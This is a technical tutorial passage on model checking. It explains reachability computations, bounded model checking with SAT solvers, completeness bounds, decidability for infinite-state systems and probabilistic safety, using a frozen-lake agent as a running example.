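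Checkers can also combine decision diagrams with SMT solvers, relatives of SAT solvers that also handle arithmetic. *Bounded Model Checking of RISC-V Machine Code* (2025) describes a checker for RISC-V processors' machine code that uses decision diagrams for arithmetic and logic, which leaves fewer questions for the SMT solvers. The combination ran faster than the solvers alone.

Memory is still the usual limit for decision diagrams. Sølvsten and van de Pol ran 150 tests in which no diagram exceeded two million nodes, or 48 mebibytes, but they had chosen models that their program, Adiar, could solve. When diagrams outgrow main memory, ordinary programs slow down by several orders of magnitude because they fetch scattered data from disk. Adiar reads and writes the disk in long runs instead. On diagrams that fit in memory, it is about ten times slower than ordinary programs, but its speed hardly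 depends on how much memory the computer has.

### Predecessors

The predecessor set Pre(S) comes from the same computation with the transition relation reversed. With formulas, the program first renames the bits of S to their primed versions and then eliminates the primed bits instead of the unprimed ones:

Pre(S)(x) = ∃x′. T(x, x′) ∧ S(x′)

To compute Pre(S) with a matrix, the program takes the OR of the columns for the states in S instead of the rows. For S = {0, 4}, the result has a 1 in rows 0, 1, 4 and 8, so Pre({0, 4}) = {0, 1, 4, 8}. This set includes cell 1 because the agent can slip from there into cell 0.

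Applying Post to a set and then Pre to the result may not return the original set. One step forward from {0, 4} gives {0, 4, 8}, and one step back from there gives {0, 1, 4, 8, 9}. Cells 1, 8 and 9 are included because they also have successors in {0, 4, 8}.

The explicit method needs a table of predecessors, which a program can make by going through all the transitions once and recording each one under its target state. This is easy for the lake's 36 transitions. It is much harder if a simulator or a language model computes the successors, because these only compute steps forward. To find every predecessor of a state, the program would have to query the simulator or model at every state that might lead there, including states the agent never reaches.

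Unreachable states can also slow down computations that use decision diagrams. McMillan checked an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of several devices may use a shared connection. In normal operation, exactly one token circulates among its cells. The backward computation also covered states with several tokens, which the circuit never enters, and the diagrams for these states had the same structure as the rotation example. For one property, the checking time doubled with every added cell. McMillan then computed the reachable states forwards and restricted the backward computation to them. The running time then grew only with the square of the number of cells.

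## Computing the states reachable in exactly N steps

Applying Post to the initial states gives the exactly-1 set, applying it again gives the exactly-2 set, and so on. If E(N) stands for the exactly-N set, the rule is

E(0) = Q₀ and E(N + 1) = Post(E(N))

The rule works because a run of N + 1 steps is a run of N steps followed by one more transition. On the lake, the goal-seeking policy gives these sets:

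| N | Exactly-N set |
|---|---|
| 0 | {0} |
| 1 | {0, 4} |
| 2 | {0, 4, 8} |
| 3 | {0, 4, 8, 9} |
| 4 | {0, 4, 8, 9, 10, 13} |
| 5 | {0, 4, 6, 8, 9, 10, 13, 14} |
| 6 | {0, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, 13, 14, 15} |
| 7 | {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, 13, 14, 15} |

The hole at cell 5 first appears at N = 6, so no run can fall in earlier.

Each set in the table contains the one before it, which isn't true of every system. Here the agent can stay in cell 0, so E(0) is a subset of E(1). Adding states to a set can only add successors, so E(1) is a subset of E(2), and so on. On this lake, the exactly-N set and the at-most-N set are therefore the same. They can be very different in a system where the agent has to leave its initial states.

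### Powers of the transition matrix

If T is the Boolean transition matrix and the row vector v marks the initial states, then vTᴺ marks the states reachable in exactly N steps. The entry of T² in row i and column j is the OR, over all states k, of (Tᵢₖ AND Tₖⱼ), so it is 1 when the system can go from i to j in two steps through some state k. Likewise, the entry of Tᴺ in row i and column j is 1 when there is a path of exactly N steps from i to j.

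A program can compute high powers of T quickly by repeated squaring. Multiplying T by itself gives T², multiplying T² by itself gives T⁴, and six squarings reach T⁶⁴. Since 100 = 64 + 32 + 4, the program then gets the set of states reachable in exactly 100 steps by multiplying v by T⁴, T³² and T⁶⁴ in turn. This takes nine multiplications instead of 100.

However, most of the nine multiplications take more operations than a single step does. With n states, multiplying a vector by a matrix takes about n² elementary operations, and multiplying two matrices in the ordinary way takes about n³. For the lake's 16 cells, 100 single steps take 25,600 operations and repeated squaring takes 25,344. For 1,000 states, the single steps take 100 million operations and repeated squaring takes 6 billion.

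Squaring also fills the matrix. T has 36 ones for the lake, but T¹⁶ has 148, because by then the agent can get from almost any cell to almost any other. A successor table needs at most 36 checks per step, or 3,600 for 100 steps, and squaring loses that advantage. It also does extra work on states the agent never enters, since the matrix covers every starting state. A safety check needs every step, but squaring skips some. For example, T³² and T⁶⁴ don't show which states are reachable at step 37. Squaring is useful mainly when the system is small and N is large, or when the same Tᴺ is needed for many sets of initial states.

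### A robot that has to keep moving

A robot stands on a ring of four cells, numbered 0 to 3, and at every step it must move to one of the two neighbouring cells. From cell 0 it can go to 1 or 3, and from either of those to 0 or 2. If it starts at cell 0, the set of cells it can reach in exactly N steps is {0} for N = 0, {1, 3} for every odd N, and {0, 2} for every even N above 0, so the sequence of sets never converges.

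We can still work out all of them. Each set determines the next, and E(3) equals E(1), so the sequence repeats from there. The robot is in cell 1 or 3 at every odd step and in cell 0 or 2 at every even step. A finite system has finitely many sets of states, so its sequence must eventually repeat, but this can take a long time. For example, suppose a system consists of six separate one-way loops with 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 cells, and one cell in each loop is an initial state. This system has only 41 states, but its exactly-N sets first repeat after 30,030 steps.

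Now suppose that a mechanical press comes down on cell 2 at every odd step, so the unsafe set is {2} when N is odd and empty when N is even. The robot is never in cell 2 at an odd step, so the exactly-N sets prove it safe. The at-most-N sets cannot prove this, because taking the union over steps discards the time at which the robot could be in each cell. From N = 2 onwards they contain all four cells, so at N = 3 the check finds cell 2 in the set while the press is down and raises a false alarm.

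Another remedy is to include the time in the state. Each state then pairs a cell with either "odd" or "even", and the only unsafe state is (2, odd). The robot can reach four of the eight pairs: (0, even), (2, even), (1, odd) and (3, odd). With this model, the at-most-N sets also give the right answer.

The proof depends on the robot moving at every step. If it can pause once, it can follow the run 0, 0, 1, 2 and be under the press at step 3.

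### Searching for one run with a SAT solver

To show that an agent is unsafe, one bad run is enough, and computing the whole set E(N) is more work than the question requires. *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 1999) introduced a method that looks only for the run. (BDDs are binary decision diagrams.) The method, bounded model checking, makes N + 1 copies of the state variables, x₀ to xN, one for each moment of the run. It then writes the formula

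I(x₀) ∧ T(x₀, x₁) ∧ … ∧ T(xN₋₁, xN) ∧ U(xN)

where I is true for the initial states and U for the unsafe ones. If a SAT solver finds values that make the formula true, they spell out a counterexample state by state. If it proves that there are none, the exactly-N set contains no unsafe state.

The formula is closely related to the successor computation with decision diagrams. If we removed its last part and eliminated the variables x₀ to xN₋₁, it would describe E(N). Eliminating these variables can make the diagrams extremely large, but the solver does not do this. Each further step adds a copy of T, so the formula's length grows in proportion to N, but the time needed to solve it may grow much faster.

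On the lake, each copy has four bits. The initial state is ¬a₀ ∧ ¬b₀ ∧ ¬c₀ ∧ ¬d₀, and the four holes are

U = (¬a ∧ b ∧ d) ∨ (a ∧ ¬b ∧ c ∧ d) ∨ (a ∧ b ∧ ¬c ∧ ¬d)

where the first bracket covers cells 5 and 7, the second cell 11 and the third cell 12. Under the goal-seeking policy, the formula is unsatisfiable for N = 0 to 5. For N = 6 it has 28 variables, which can take about 268 million combinations of values. Exactly one combination makes it true: 0000, 0100, 1000, 1001, 1010, 0110, 0101. This is the run 0, 4, 8, 9, 10, 6, 5.

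*Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) describes how a solver searches without trying the combinations one after another. The formula first becomes a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of several conditions to hold. The solver guesses the value of a variable and fills in every other value that the clauses then force. On the lake, the clauses force some values before any guess. The agent starts in cell 0 and can only be in cell 0 or 4 next, so a₁, c₁ and d₁ must be 0, while b₁ stays open. If the solver guesses b₁ = 0, the agent is still in cell 0 with five moves left, too few to reach a hole, and the search runs into contradictions. The solver traces each contradiction back to the guesses that caused it and adds a clause ruling out that combination. It then returns to the guess at fault, which may be many guesses back. The new clauses keep it from repeating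 those combinations elsewhere in the search.

In practice, a checker runs the formula for N = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Yu, Che and Zhang (2025) explain in *FRAIG-BMC* that the checker can reuse the clauses it learned at one N for the next, which is usually faster than starting again. Because N increases one step at a time, the first counterexample found is as short as possible. *2LS for Program Analysis* (2023) notes that the checker can also assume in the formula for N that all earlier states were safe, since the previous rounds established this.

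If the checker finds no unsafe state within N steps, longer runs remain unchecked. A full proof requires an N large enough to cover every reachable state, or an induction argument added to the formula.

### Unsafe states that the agent can leave again

The formula tests only the last state, xN, so on its own it can miss an unsafe state that the agent enters and then leaves. TU Graz's *SAT-Based Model Checking*, a set of lecture slides, describes a counter that goes from 0 to 7 and then starts again. If 4 is the unsafe value, the formula is satisfiable only for N = 4, 12, 20 and so on. Someone who checks it only for N = 10 gets "unsatisfiable" and may conclude that the first ten steps are safe, although the counter reached 4 at step 4.

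The simplest way to close this gap is to check every N from 0 upwards. *Formalizing the Soundness of the Encoding Methods of SAT-based Model Checking* (2020) defines safety up to a bound this way, with a separate condition for each length. Alternatively, a single formula can test every state in the run, with U(x₀) ∨ U(x₁) ∨ … ∨ U(xN) in place of U(xN). According to a theorem in the TU Graz slides, this formula is satisfiable exactly when there is a counterexample of at most N steps. The counterexample found this way may not be the shortest.

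The modeller can also make the unsafe states absorbing, so a run that enters one stays there. The lake model already does this for the holes, so checking the last state at N = 100 covers every fall in the first 100 steps. Making the counter stop at 4 would have the same effect.

### Dead ends

A dead end is a state with no successor. It can make a check pass without having checked anything.

Suppose the ice is not slippery and the agent always chooses DOWN. It goes through cells 0, 4 and 8 and falls into the hole at cell 12 on its third move. Gymnasium ends the game there, so a modeller might give cell 12 no successor. Then E(3) = {12}, but E(4) and all later sets are empty. For N = 10 the formula is unsatisfiable for any choice of U, even if every cell is unsafe, because the model has no runs of ten steps.

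Testing all the states of the run does not help, because that formula still requires a complete ten-step run. The theorem in the TU Graz slides therefore holds only if every state has a successor, and both the 1999 paper and the 2003 survey by Biere and colleagues state this assumption. If cell 12 is absorbing, as in the model used here, E(N) is {12} for every N from 3 onwards, and both versions of the formula find the fall. Checking N = 0, 1, 2 and so on also finds it at N = 3, even in the model with the dead end, but the passes from N = 4 onwards would still be no evidence of safety.

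Dead ends can also come from assumptions. Engineers often restrict the inputs a system can receive, and Yu and colleagues show how to add such restrictions to the formula as one more condition, joined to the rest with "and". An assumption that contradicts the model removes runs. For example, suppose a robot's battery starts with five units and loses one at every step, but the modeller assumes that the battery is never empty. No run of five or more steps satisfies this assumption, so every check from N = 5 onwards passes.

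A quick test is to use the solver to check whether the formula is satisfiable without U. If it isn't, no run of length N exists, so the original check passes whichever states are unsafe. If it is, at least one run reaches step N, but others may have ended earlier, and checking only step N can miss an unsafe state on one of those. A more thorough test searches for reachable dead ends by treating them as the unsafe set. The modeller then has to decide whether the real system also stops at each one. If it does, a transition from the state to itself is the right fix. If the model is missing a transition, a self-loop only hides the mistake.

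### The early comparisons with decision diagrams

In 1999 Biere and colleagues tested their method on problems chosen because decision diagrams were known to handle them badly. One was a circuit for multiplying two 16-bit numbers by repeated shifting and adding. They checked that each output bit matched the same bit from a second multiplier of a different design. Checking i + 1 steps is enough for output bit i, counting from 0, so the bounded check was a complete proof in this case. The decision-diagram program took 25 seconds for bit 0 and 1,741 seconds (29 minutes) for bit 7, and at bit 8 it exceeded a gigabyte of memory. The better of two SAT solvers proved all 16 bits in under 18 minutes, using at most five megabytes.

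The 2003 survey added tests by engineers at three companies. The table shows a few of the results, with the time each program took:

| System | Steps (N) | Decision diagrams | SAT solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier, bit 7 | 8 | 1,741 s | 7 s |
| IBM, design 4 | 24 | 261 s | 3.7 s |
| Intel, circuit 4 | 11 | 6,189 s | 1.9 s |
| Intel, circuit 7 | 20 | 2,795 s | 236 s |
| Compaq, Alpha processor | 26 | 32,940 s | 19 s |
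| Compaq, Alpha processor | 144 | 44,550 s | 10,820 s |

IBM's 13 designs all had known bugs. Chaff, a SAT solver released in 2001, found them all in at most 381 seconds each, while IBM's decision-diagram checker failed on three designs in the better of its two configurations. An older solver, GRASP, failed on five designs, and a version of it tuned for the task failed on three, so part of SAT's advantage came from then-recent progress in SAT solving. Of Intel's 17 circuits, the SAT-based program solved 14 and the decision-diagram program solved 10.

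Some of these comparisons gave the SAT solvers an advantage. The Intel programs ran with their default settings, and Biere and colleagues mention that a variable order chosen by hand could reverse the results. A decision-diagram program that finishes without finding an error has also checked more, since it has covered runs of every length and a bounded check covers only those of up to N steps. However, for finding bugs a few dozen steps away, differences of a hundredfold or more are too large for settings to explain.

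The advantage shrank as the runs got longer. On the Alpha processor's memory system, the SAT solver was more than 1,700 times as fast at 26 steps but only four times as fast at 144. The survey put the usual practical limit at 60 to 80 steps. It also reported little connection between the problems that were hard for one method and those that were hard for the other. Companies, it reported, had begun to run both, sometimes side by side until one finished.

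### Bounded model checking today

The 1999 paper won several awards. According to JKU's web page about the paper, *Bounded Model Checking*, it received one of them in 2017 for replacing specialised procedures with general-purpose SAT solvers and for promoting the idea that the purpose of model checking is to find bugs.

Bounded model checking is still used mainly to find bugs. *The rIC3 Hardware Model Checker* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that came first in two tracks of the 2024 hardware model checking competition. In competitions, rIC3 runs 16 searches in parallel. Eleven use IC3 (an algorithm that looks for an inductive invariant), one uses a form of induction, and four use bounded model checking. Bounded model checking is also easy to implement, taking up 115 of the program's roughly 10,600 lines of code.

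The largest N a solver can handle depends heavily on the system. In *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how solving time grew for 766 circuits from the hardware competitions as N went from 1 to 100. It grew linearly for 333 circuits, polynomially for 268 and exponentially for 148, and 17 could not be classified. In one circuit it grew exponentially for odd N and linearly for even N. Neither the circuits' descriptions nor several standard measures of a formula's structure gave an obvious sign of which group a circuit would fall into.

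Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the information the solver must keep about earlier steps. As it works through the steps in order, its learned clauses come to summarise what the earlier steps allow. The most precise summary possible at a given step describes the exactly-N set for that step, restricted to runs that have not yet met an unsafe state. In many of the linear circuits, these summaries stayed below a fixed size however large N became. In most of the exponential circuits that they could measure, the summaries grew exponentially too. The evidence for the exponential circuits is weaker because computing the summaries often exceeded the available time or memory. Shuffling the clauses in linear cases, which leaves their meaning unchanged, raised the solving time by 738 per cent on average.

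Yu and colleagues report how large an N current programs can reach in an hour. Each of their 17 test problems compares a circuit with a version of itself whose memory elements have been moved. A standard bounded checker reached 1,300 steps on one problem but no more than 42 on any of the others. Their own program merges parts of the formula that always have the same value, which are common when two similar circuits run side by side. It got further than both existing programs on 14 of the problems, reaching 36 steps instead of 5 on a circuit for the SHA-256 hash function, for example, but it got less far on the other three.

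The method has also spread from circuits to software, where the checker unrolls a program's loops a fixed number of times. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) lists the checkers CBMC for C, Kani for Rust and JBMC for Java. Many software checkers, including the one that *ESBMC* (2026) surveys, pass the formula to an SMT solver. In *Agentic Model Checking*, language models write the properties to check and the assumptions about a function's inputs, and an existing bounded checker determines whether the properties hold. Language models, like people, can write contradictory assumptions, so that danger applies here too.

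*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) applies the idea to agents whose tasks end after a limited number of steps. If no task takes more than k steps, checking every run of up to k steps covers everything the agent can do. Because language-model agents behave partly at random, the paper also defines a probabilistic version, which requires only that the property hold with probability at least 1 − δ. This is a much weaker guarantee. The goal-seeking policy on the lake falls into a hole in about 18 per cent of games, so it would pass with δ = 0.2.

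## Computing the states reachable in at most N steps, and knowing when to stop

A safety check has to cover every moment of a run, so it usually needs the at-most-N set. If R(N) stands for this set, the rule is

R(0) = Q₀ and R(N + 1) = R(N) ∪ Post(R(N))

Each round keeps the old states and adds their successors, so the set never shrinks. In a finite system, it must eventually stop growing.

The exactly-N computation gives the states reachable in at most N steps if the modeller first adds a transition from every state to itself. The changed system can pause at any step. Removing the pauses from one of its N-step runs leaves a run of the original system with N steps or fewer, and adding pauses to a shorter run stretches it to N steps. In matrix form, T becomes T OR I, where I has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Repeated squaring then no longer skips states. On the lake, four squarings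 give (T OR I)¹⁶, which covers all runs of up to 16 steps from every cell. That is enough for any policy, because the shortest route between any two of the 16 cells, if one exists, has at most 15 steps.

The extra transitions are safe to use only for this purpose, because in other analyses they would let the robot on the ring wait under the press and would hide dead ends.

### Expanding only the new states

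The rule above recomputes the successors of old states in every round, although it has already added them. The frontier version avoids this. The frontier F(N) contains the states that step N added, and the program computes successors only for those:

F(0) = Q₀, F(N + 1) = Post(F(N)) without the states in R(N), and R(N + 1) = R(N) ∪ F(N + 1)

Expanding only the frontier misses no states, because a state that is in R(N) but not in F(N) was already in R(N − 1), so its successors are already in R(N). NuSMV's *Reachability Analysis* describes this version as an improvement on the standard computation. For the lake under the goal-seeking policy, the plain rule expands 48 cells over eight rounds, counting repeats, and the frontier version expands 13, each once. In a one-way corridor of 1,000 cells, the figures are 500,500 and 1,000.

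With decision diagrams, fewer states do not always mean less work, because a small irregular set can need a larger diagram than a big regular one. Any set that contains F(N) and lies within R(N) leads to the same R(N + 1), so the program can expand whichever such set has the smallest diagram.

### Breadth-first search with a record of parents

With explicit states, the frontier version is breadth-first search. The program keeps a queue of states to expand and a table of all states found so far. The table also stores each state's parent, the state from which the search first reached it.

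1. Put the initial states in the queue and the table. If one of them is unsafe, stop.
2. Take the first state q from the queue and compute its successors. Ignore those already in the table, and record each new one with q as its parent.
3. If a new state is unsafe, stop and follow the parents back to an initial state. Otherwise, put the new states at the end of the queue.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the queue is empty. The table then contains every reachable state, and none is unsafe.

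On the lake under the goal-seeking policy, the computation gives the following sets if it continues past the hole:

| N | New cells, with parents | Size of the at-most-N set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 (from 0) | 2 |
| 2 | 8 (from 4) | 3 |
| 3 | 9 (from 8) | 4 |
| 4 | 10 and 13 (from 9) | 6 |
| 5 | 6 and 14 (from 10) | 8 |
| 6 | 2 and 5 (from 6), 15 (from 14) | 11 |
| 7 | 1 and 3 (from 2) | 13 |
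| 8 | none | 13 |

A search that tests each new cell stops at the hole in cell 5, after expanding seven cells. Tracing parents back from cell 5 to cell 0 gives the counterexample 0, 4, 8, 9, 10, 6, 5. No counterexample is shorter, because the search finds all states at distance N before any at distance N + 1.

Depth-first search, which follows one run as far as it can before trying another, also finds every reachable state. But its counterexamples can be needlessly long, which makes the cause of a failure harder to find. If the model allows every action on the lake, the agent can fall in after two moves, by going 0, 1, 5. A depth-first search might instead return the ten-move path 0, 4, 8, 9, 13, 14, 10, 6, 2, 1, 5.

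A program that works with decision diagrams has no table for storing parents, but it can keep the frontiers instead. When an unsafe state appears in F(6), the program computes that state's predecessors, picks one in F(5), and repeats this step back to F(0). On the lake, the predecessors of cell 5 are cells 5 and 6, and only 6 is in F(5) = {6, 14}.

Memory usually limits explicit search, since the table of states has to hold every state found so far. Some programs save memory by storing only a short hash of each state, but they can then mistake a new state for an earlier one with the same hash.

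This policy is safe for 5 steps, because R(5) contains no hole, but it can reach a hole later. If games ended after five moves, the 5-step result would be enough. For longer games it is not, and the table shows that the search was unfinished, because the set grew from six cells to eight at the fifth step.

### Why one unchanged step is enough

Suppose a round adds nothing, so that R(N + 1) = R(N). The next round applies the same rule to the same set:

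R(N + 2) = R(N + 1) ∪ Post(R(N + 1)) = R(N) ∪ Post(R(N)) = R(N + 1) = R(N)

The same argument applies to every later round, so all later sets equal R(N). Every reachable state is in some R(k), and every R(k) is contained in R(N), so R(N) is the set of all reachable states. It is a fixed point, meaning that another step leaves it unchanged.

The computation always reaches a fixed point in a finite system, because every round before that point adds at least one state. Hespanha's *Reachability* bounds the number of these rounds by the number of states minus the number of initial states. For the lake, this allows up to 15 rounds of growth. The goal-seeking policy needs seven, and the eighth round confirms that the set is complete.

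Each at-most-N set contains the one before it, so a program can check whether two consecutive sets are equal by comparing their sizes instead of their contents. This does not work for exactly-N sets. For the robot on the ring, these sets alternate between {1, 3} and {0, 2}, which have the same size but no cell in common.

The stopping test is easy to get wrong. In Mitra's lecture slides, *Safety Verification*, the loop runs "until" the new set differs from the old one, when it should run until they are equal. On the lake, this loop would stop after one round with {0, 4}, and the goal-seeking policy would pass as safe. One version of the loop in Hespanha's slides has "or" where it needs "and", so it would run forever after finding an unsafe state. Both are obviously misprints, but a program that copied the first would produce false proofs of safety. Testing the program on a small system with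 a known counterexample would expose the error.

### How large N has to be for a bounded check

A SAT-based bounded checker does not compute R(N), so it cannot use an empty frontier to decide when to stop. Finding no unsafe state within N steps proves safety only if N is large enough. Biere and colleagues call such an N a completeness threshold.

One such value is the greatest distance from the start to any reachable state, where a state's distance is the length of the shortest run that leads to it. If an unsafe state is reachable, some run reaches it within that many steps. This is also the N at which the at-most-N sets stop growing, so it is 7 for the goal-seeking policy.

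Another sufficient bound is the length of the longest run that never repeats a state. A shortest run to a state never repeats one, because cutting out the loop would make it shorter. The longest run without a repeat is therefore at least as long as the shortest run to each reachable state.

Abdulaziz and Berger (2020), in *Computing Plan-Length Bounds Using Lengths of Longest Paths*, also discuss a looser bound, based on the largest number of different states that a single run can visit if it may return to earlier ones. For the lake, the bounds from cell 0 are:

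| Sufficient value of N | Goal-seeking policy | Every action allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest shortest distance | 7 | 6 |
| Longest run without a repeated state | 7 | 10 |
| Most different states in one run, minus 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Number of states, minus 1 | 15 | 15 |

Allowing every action opens shortcuts, which reduce the shortest distances, but it also opens detours, which lengthen the longest run.

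The first two bounds can differ enormously. Abdulaziz and Berger give a two-bit system in which every state can reach every other in one step. The greatest shortest distance is therefore 1, but a run can visit all four states before repeating one, so the other bound is 3. With 20 bits, the bounds are 1 and 1,048,575.

Which bound is easier to compute depends on the method. Given a list of transitions, breadth-first search finds the greatest shortest distance from the start in time proportional to the number of transitions. Finding the longest run without a repeated state is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. But a program that can list all the transitions can compute the reachable set directly, so it doesn't need a bound.

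The longer bound is easier for a SAT solver to check. The solver can search for a run of N steps with no repeated state if the usual formula also requires all the states in the run to be different. If no such run exists for N = 8, then 7 is a sufficient bound. The greatest shortest distance is harder to check because, for every run of N + 1 steps, there must be a run of at most N steps that ends in the same state. As Biere and colleagues point out, this condition combines "for every" with "there is", and an ordinary SAT formula can express only "there is".

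Comparing every pair of states to ensure that they all differ takes 5,050 comparisons for a run of 100 steps, and the number grows with the square of the run's length. Clarke, Kroening and colleagues (2005), in *Computational challenges in bounded model checking*, reduce this to roughly N log N by sorting the states inside the formula, so that only neighbours in the sorted order need comparing. This does not help when N is huge. A system with n bits may need an N close to 2ⁿ, which makes the formula exponentially long, and solving it can take time exponential in that length. Clarke and colleagues therefore put the worst case for a complete bounded check at doubly exponential in n, whereas computing the reachable set is only singly exponential.

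Taking the unsafe set into account can sometimes reduce the bound. A shortest counterexample passes only through safe states until its last step, so we only need to measure distances within the safe part of the system and add one. For example, if the check is looking for collisions and a machine runs a 1,000-step shutdown routine after each one, the states of that routine do not count toward the bound. Clarke and colleagues mention this idea as the "predicated diameter".

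Experience with these bounds is mixed. *Theta as a Horn Solver* describes a program verifier that uses a loop-free check in its bounded search to detect finite state spaces. *Cost Optimal Planning as Satisfiability* (2021) studies planning, the search for sequences of actions that lead to a goal. It concludes that the length of the longest run without a repeat is not a practical bound because it is too hard to compute or estimate closely. Abdulaziz and Berger also found it impractical to compute directly for most planning problems. They had more success splitting a problem into small parts, computing this length for each part and combining the results into a bound for the whole. In many cases, their bounds were orders of magnitude smaller than those of earlier methods. The greatest shortest distance cannot be used this way, because the distances in the parts do not limit the distance in the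 whole.

### When the number of states is infinite

The proof that the loop ends relies on the system being finite. For example, a counter that starts at 0 and increases by 1 at every step has the at-most-N set {0, 1, …, N}, which grows forever as N increases. If the unsafe value is 1,000, the loop finds it after 1,000 steps. If the unsafe value is −1, the counter is safe, but the loop runs forever without proving it. An observer can never tell whether the loop is about to find a counterexample or will run forever.

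A counter in a real computer has finitely many values, but the loop may still take too long to go through them. A 64-bit counter has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ values, which would take 585 years at a billion steps per second.

The loop can end even when the system has infinitely many states. Hespanha analyses a water tank with a pump that switches on half a time unit after the level falls to 1 and off half a time unit after it rises to 2. The level can take infinitely many values, but one round of the loop can add a whole interval of them. If the tank starts with the pump off and a level between 1 and 3, the sets stop growing after one full pump cycle, and the level stays between 0.5 and 3.

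Reachability is decidable for some classes of infinite systems, which means that some algorithm always halts with the right answer. That algorithm is often more complicated than the loop above.

| Type of system | What makes it infinite | Is reachability decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Pushdown system | a stack of unlimited height, as in a program with recursive calls | yes, in polynomial time |
| Petri net or vector addition system | counters that cannot go below 0 and that the system cannot test for being 0 | yes, but the worst case is extremely slow |
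| Pushdown vector addition system | a stack and such counters together | yes |
| Initialized rectangular automaton | quantities that change at constant rates, with resets when the rates change | yes |
| Counter machine | two or more counters that the system can test for being 0 | no |

The tank belongs to the fourth class, for which Hespanha states that the ordinary loop always ends. The resets do not change the tank's behaviour, because the level at each switch is already known.

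The second and last rows differ only in whether the system can test a counter for 0. Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that two counters with this test are enough to simulate any computer program, so a general reachability algorithm would decide whether any given program halts. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. Esparza and Krasotin (2025), in *Regular Model Checking for Systems with Effectively Regular Reachability Relation*, describe the same obstacle for systems whose states are strings of any length, such as a row of arbitrarily many processes. These systems can simulate a Turing machine even when a simple automaton can recognise every transition.

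A decidable problem can still be infeasible to solve in practice. Reachability for Petri nets is Ackermann-complete, so the worst-case running time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. Limiting the number of counters makes the problem much easier. *Reachability in Five-Dimensional Vector Addition Systems Is PSPACE-Complete* (2026) places the problem with five counters in the same complexity class as reachability in finite systems described by formulas.

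*PVASS Reachability is Decidable* (2025) showed that reachability is decidable for systems that combine a stack with counters, which had long been an open question. *Solving the Reachability Problem for Branching Vector Addition Systems* (2026) did the same for systems whose runs branch like trees. It lists the problem as still open for unordered data nets, a further extension of Petri nets.

Many safety questions can be answered without solving full reachability. To check that a queue never holds more than ten messages, we only need to know whether its counter can reach 11 or more, whatever the values of the other counters. This weaker question, called coverability, is decidable for Petri nets and several other kinds of infinite-state system.

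### From possible to probable

Working out how likely the agent is to fall in takes the transition probabilities. Let P(s, s′) be the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step, and p(N, s) the probability of entering the unsafe set U within N steps from s. Parker (2011), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, gives the general recurrence:

- p(N, s) = 1 if s is in U
- p(0, s) = 0 if s is not in U
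- p(N + 1, s) = the sum over all s′ of P(s, s′) · p(N, s′) if s is not in U

The first line treats unsafe states as absorbing, which lets a bounded check test only the last state. Katoen's *Model Checking Meets Probability* does the same with probabilities. Only the unsafe states can be treated this way, because giving every state a chance of pausing, like the extra transitions at the start of this section, would change the probabilities.

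On the lake, the agent in cell 6 has a 1/3 chance of falling in on its next move, so p(1, 6) = 1/3. Cell 10 leads to cell 6 with probability 1/3, and its other successors are more than one step from a hole, so p(2, 10) = 1/9. In the same way, p(3, 9) = 1/27, p(4, 8) = 1/81, p(5, 4) = 1/243 and p(6, 0) = 1/729. Further rounds give the chance of falling in from the start:

| Within N steps | Chance of falling in |
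|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 1/729, or 0.0014 |
| 7 | 7/2,187, or 0.0032 |
| 8 | 38/6,561, or 0.0058 |
| 100 | 0.16 |
| no limit | 3/17, or 0.176 |

By Gymnasium's limit of 100 steps, the agent has reached the goal in about 74 per cent of games and fallen into a hole in 16 per cent. In the remaining 10 per cent, it is still on the ice.

The last row of the table comes from a set of equations. Without a step limit, the chance f(s) of ever falling in must equal the average of the chances at the next cells. From cell 0, the agent stays put with probability 2/3 and moves to cell 4 with probability 1/3, so f(0) = 2/3 · f(0) + 1/3 · f(4), and therefore f(0) = f(4). Similar steps show that cells 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9 have the same value, x. These cells all share this value because an agent in any of them eventually passes through cell 9, and must do so before it can reach the hole or the goal.

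Five equations remain, each multiplied by 3:

- Cell 14: 3f(14) = f(13) + f(14) + 0, so f(13) = 2f(14)
- Cell 13: 3f(13) = x + f(13) + f(14), so f(14) = x/3 and f(13) = 2x/3
- Cell 9: 3x = x + f(10) + f(13), so f(10) = 4x/3
- Cell 10: 3f(10) = x + f(6) + f(14), so f(6) = 8x/3
- Cell 6: 3f(6) = 1 + x + f(10), so 8x = 1 + 7x/3 and x = 3/17

The 0 in the first equation is the chance of falling into the hole from the goal, and the 1 in the last is the chance from the hole itself. The chance of falling in is therefore 8/17 from cell 6, 4/17 from cell 10, 2/17 from cell 13 and 1/17 from cell 14. The result for cell 0 matches the 0.18 that Gross and colleagues computed with Storm. The chance of reaching the goal is 14/17, or 0.8235. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* reports 0.822 because its model rounds the chance of the intended move to 0.33.

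The equations have a unique solution only if the states that cannot reach U are set to 0 beforehand. Parker illustrates this with a state that only leads to itself. Its equation is f(s) = f(s), which any number satisfies. The always-up policy has the same problem in all four of its cells. Any four equal values satisfy their equations, so 0.5 would fit as well as the correct value, 0. A search of the transition graph therefore has to come first, to find which states can reach U.

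Solving the equations exactly takes time that grows with the cube of the number of states, so for large models programs usually iterate the recurrence instead. Unlike the reachable set, the probabilities may never settle at their final values. Katoen's example simulates a six-sided die by tossing a coin. The chance of rolling a four is 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/128 + …, which adds up to 1/6, but any finite number of tosses gives less.

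The program therefore has to stop early, and the usual stopping rule can give inaccurate results. According to *Sound Value Iteration* (2018), model checkers typically stop when the values change by less than a chosen tolerance from one round to the next. On the lake, each later round closes only about 2.4 per cent of the remaining gap to the true value. With a tolerance of 0.001, the iteration stops after about 87 rounds and reports a chance of roughly 0.15 instead of 0.176. The error is more than 20 times the tolerance and makes the policy look safer than it is.

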